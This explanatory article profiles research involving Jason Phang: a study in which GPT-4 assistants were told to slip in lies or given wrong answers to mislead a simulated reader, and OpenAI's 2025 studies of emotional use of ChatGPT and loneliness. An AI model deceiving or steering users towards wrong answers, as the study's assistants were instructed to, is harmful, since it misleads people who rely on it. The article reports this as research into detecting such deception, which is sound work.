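Safety during pretraining has become more pressing for open models because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune away behaviour that the developer added at the end of training. EleutherAI now works on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. It also runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, a research organisation that Korbak and Perez belonged to when they wrote the 2023 paper. That paper doesn't show whether conditional training would resist this kind of tampering, because its attacks used prompts and did not change the weights.

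### Assistants that mislead

In the 2024 study of misleading assistants, Phang returned to QuALITY and to the problem of a judge who knows less than the adviser, this time with one adviser and no opponent. A model acting as the "user" did not have the full story but could ask up to five questions. GPT-4, acting as the assistant, could give hints but not state the answer.

Hou and colleagues tested three kinds of assistant. The first had the right answer and was told to help. The second had the right answer and was told to slip in subtle lies. The third had a wrong answer marked as correct and the same instructions as the first. The table shows how often the user chose the right answer when GPT-4 also played the user. Each figure comes from 500 trials, except those without an assistant, which come from 100.

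| What the user could read | No assistant | Truthful assistant | Assistant told to lie | Assistant given a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the story | 31% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| A summary | 37% | 87.4% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
| An excerpt | 43% | 85.2% | 81.6% | 70.0% |

Instructing the assistant to lie did less damage than giving it the wrong answer. Hou and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made GPT-4 less likely to lie. If so, the larger drop shows the effect of an assistant unintentionally passing on a mistake, which is probably more common than deliberate deception.

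The assistant with the wrong answer also steered users towards that particular answer. When GPT-4 acted as the user and saw none of the story, 66% of its wrong answers were the planted one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When it could read an excerpt, the share fell to 54%.

Even so, users with a misleading assistant did far better than users with no assistant. The assistant had to answer questions about the story, and many of its answers contained true and useful details. This makes the problem harder to deal with, because a person who stopped using the assistant would get more answers wrong.

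The study's main weakness is that a language model played the user, and a person might be more or less suspicious. The researchers also didn't warn the simulated user that the assistant might be unreliable, and they tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on short science fiction stories. They presented the work as groundwork for experiments with human participants.

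## What has Phang done and said at OpenAI?

Most of Phang's known work at OpenAI concerns the risk that people will come to depend emotionally on a chatbot. OpenAI raised this risk in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that could answer speech aloud in an average of 320 milliseconds, about as fast as a person. The company warned that a humanlike voice might lead people to treat the model as human and trust it too much.

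Some early testers spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these remarks harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. Talking to the model might help lonely people, but it might also reduce their need for human company and harm healthy relationships. OpenAI also wrote in the card that people who get used to interrupting a chatbot might come to expect to do the same with other people. Phang worked on the card, but its credits don't link him to this risk.

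### Detecting emotional conversations

OpenAI had promised to study the problem further, and the results came out in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) combined an analysis of real ChatGPT use with a randomised controlled trial. Phang is the contact author, and the paper's first version marks him and Michael Lampe as primary authors. The OpenAI authors built the software for detecting emotional conversations and analysed the platform data. The MIT Media Lab authors advised on the survey questions, and the two groups designed and ran the trial together.

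To protect users' privacy, nobody read the platform conversations. Instead, a language model searched them for affective cues, which are signs of empathy, affection, support or emotional need. The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each of which is a prompt that asks the model a question about a conversation. They work on two levels:

1. Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence on the chatbot.
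2. Twenty narrower classifiers look for specific behaviour by the user or the chatbot. Each is tied to one or more of the broad ones and runs only if at least one of those has found something. Otherwise, its answer counts as "no".

One of the narrower classifiers, "Pet Name", checks whether the chatbot has called the user something like "honey" or "sweetie". The model receives the earlier messages as context but labels only the latest one, as "yes", "no" or "unsure". The prompt includes an instruction to ignore any fiction that the user wanted help writing. A conversation about a spreadsheet would normally go through only the first level, which saves a lot of computation across millions of conversations.

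In the trial, one "yes" anywhere was enough to mark a whole conversation. That makes long conversations look more emotional than they are, since every extra message is another chance for a false alarm. To see how much this mattered, the researchers tried a correction. Suppose the model judges *N* messages and says "yes" to *m* of them, and a standard conversation has *K* messages. For conversations at least that long, the corrected score is the chance that *K* messages picked at random include at least one "yes":

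score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If *K* is 5, a conversation with one "yes" among 20 messages scores 0.25 instead of 1. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users relative to the others, but the overall pattern stayed much the same.

The correction can't show whether the model recognises an affective cue correctly. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small internal set of examples and released the prompts, but they didn't publish error rates. They say the classifiers make mistakes, and recommend using them to describe patterns across many users, not to judge a single conversation.

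### A small group of heavy users

The platform study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk with ChatGPT in real time. Each day, the 1,000 users who sent the most voice messages were added to the "power users" group, and they stayed in it for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of other users of the same mode, so neither group represents ChatGPT users in general. The classifiers produced roughly 36 million labels for more than 3 million conversations.

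Power users triggered every classifier more often than the control group did, and they triggered some, including "Pet Name", more than twice as often. The researchers then examined about 6,000 power users who held over 80% of their conversations in English. Even in this group, most people triggered most classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Affective cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users on each classifier, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

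The team also followed power users over time. Among those active on at least 14 days, cues mostly stayed level or became less common, but a small number of users showed a steady increase. The platform data can't show what caused the increase. The chatbot may have encouraged these users, or something may have changed in their lives.

A survey in November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the control group and 1,743 from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority in either group considered it a friend. The survey probably missed many of the people it was meant for, because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

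The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people who had chatted enough in English. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered both the broad classifiers and narrower ones, such as "Seeking Support", more often. This is the best evidence that the classifiers detect something real, but it comes from a small group of volunteers.

### The 28-day trial

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. Participants received a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, in return for $100. Chance determined which of three modes they used:

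- text only
- a "neutral" voice, which the researchers had instructed to be formal and emotionally distant
- an "engaging" voice, instructed to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions

Participants were also randomly assigned to one of three kinds of conversation task. One group received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Another received an impersonal topic, such as how to budget, and the third could talk about anything. Combining the three modes with the three kinds of task gave nine conditions, most with between 99 and about 120 people.

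Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which covers signs of addiction such as losing control over one's use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the full statistical analysis in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The table gives their main results. A positive number means a higher score at the end of the trial, after adjusting for the person's starting score, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. A dash means they reported no statistically significant difference.

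| Comparison | Assigned by chance? | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | Yes | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

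People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. They chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation, and a fairly weak one. The correlation with the change in socialising was −0.217, which means that time spent accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change.

The link may partly exist because socialising less leads people to use ChatGPT more, as participants who socialised less at the start went on to use it slightly more. But this can't fully explain the link, because heavier use was still associated with less socialising at the end after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how much people socialised at the start. A third factor, such as a stressful month, could have caused both the heavier use and the lower socialising.

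The voice results seem to be stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to use voice or text. Both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. This advantage shrank as people spent more time talking, and with longer daily use, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text.

However, the adjustment for time weakens this evidence. Participants used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6, and text for 4.4. If a voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer harms them, adjusting for time hides that harm. The measure of time was also rough. The researchers counted any gap of more than a minute between messages as 15 seconds, so if someone spent three minutes typing a long question, most of that time was not counted. Text users may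 therefore have spent more time than was recorded, which could make text look worse than it is.

People asked to discuss personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics, and both differences faded among those who talked for longer. Among heavy users, impersonal topics carried more risk of dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for advice and decisions, but they didn't test this.

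The trial also changed how the researchers interpreted the platform data. In an early comparison of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most classifiers had triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, that difference disappeared, and the text chatbot gave more affective cues than either voice. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. That is plausible, although participants paid to talk for five minutes a day may behave differently from people who open the app for company.

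The engaging voice gave more affective cues than the neutral one, as instructed, but its users didn't clearly respond with more of their own. They also didn't end up worse off than users of the neutral voice.

### Objections to the study

More than 60% of the people recruited are missing from the results. To count as having finished, participants had to complete the main surveys, avoid missing more than three daily surveys in a row and hold at least ten conversations in their assigned mode. The researchers allowed for some missed days and technical problems, but neither paper discusses dropout among its limitations. The nine groups were similar in size at the end, which suggests that no group lost far more people than the others. But different kinds of people may have left each group. If, say, lonely people dropped out of the neutral-voice group but stayed in the engaging-voice group, the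 groups would no longer be comparable.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports, and that 28 days may be too short for well-being to change measurably. They used established questionnaires, and the platform study was partly meant to check people's answers against their behavior. But that study measured only conversations, so it couldn't confirm whether anyone was lonelier or saw less of their friends.

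A more serious gap is that everyone in the trial used a chatbot. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. Without a group that used no chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without AI if they ran the trial again.

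A later experiment partly fills this gap. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect, and that group also reported seeing more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the block ended, though only 442 people answered that survey.

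This experiment is better evidence than the 2025 trial that ordinary chatbot use can make people lonelier. But participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI may have expected to feel more sociable. The link with heavy use is also less simple, because people who spent more time with AI each day didn't benefit more from giving it up, though people who had used ChatGPT for more months or years did. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so the effect probably doesn't depend on emotional conversations.

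Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, raised a related doubt in MIT Technology Review when the 2025 papers came out. She questioned whether researchers can separate emotional use from the rest of what people do with a chatbot. Phang and colleagues concede part of the point, noting that what counts as an affective cue varies from person to person. They also distinguish the cues in a conversation from the user's reasons for having it, and their classifiers detect only the cues. For example, the classifiers would probably not flag someone who asks ChatGPT for budgeting advice every evening because they have nobody else to ask.

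Another reason for caution is that OpenAI was studying its own product, and four of its employees were authors. An independent ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers registered their questions in advance, which makes it harder to drop unwelcome results. The platform study had fewer safeguards. OpenAI's staff did that analysis themselves, and because they didn't store the conversations for the study, outsiders can't repeat it on the same data. But only a company with access to the platform could have done it, and the published results weren't especially flattering to OpenAI.

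### What Phang and OpenAI said and did next

Phang was cautious about the findings in public. In Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, published the week after the papers, he described the findings as correlations from a preliminary study and said, "we don't want to draw too strong conclusions here". He added that other studies would need to replicate the results before anyone could treat them as definitive. He also called the work preliminary in MIT Technology Review.

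His co-authors gave similar warnings. Fang cautioned against concluding that heavier use necessarily leads to harm in *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, a press report that MIT Media Lab reposted. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI told Platformer that ChatGPT was mainly a tool for work, but that effects on well-being would matter more as companies designed chatbots to be companions. Agarwal hoped the research would nudge the industry to consider these effects.

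Platformer went a little further than Phang. It interpreted the results as a sign that lonely people are more likely to seek emotional bonds with chatbots, but the trial left open whether the loneliness or the bonds came first. It also reported that the researchers had analysed over 4 million conversations from the 4,076 people surveyed. The 4 million figure matches the paper's first version, and the researchers later changed it to 3 million, but not all of those conversations came from survey respondents.

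Phang's other known public comment from this period is a July 2025 post about the pace of progress since o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an announcement written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI advised against generalising from the results. It noted that the research covered only conversations in English with participants in the United States, and that both studies excluded anyone who reported being under 18. The company also said it was updating its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave.

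In August 2025 OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders to take a break during long sessions, a step Platformer had recommended in March. In October the company announced it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It is not publicly known whether Phang worked on either measure.
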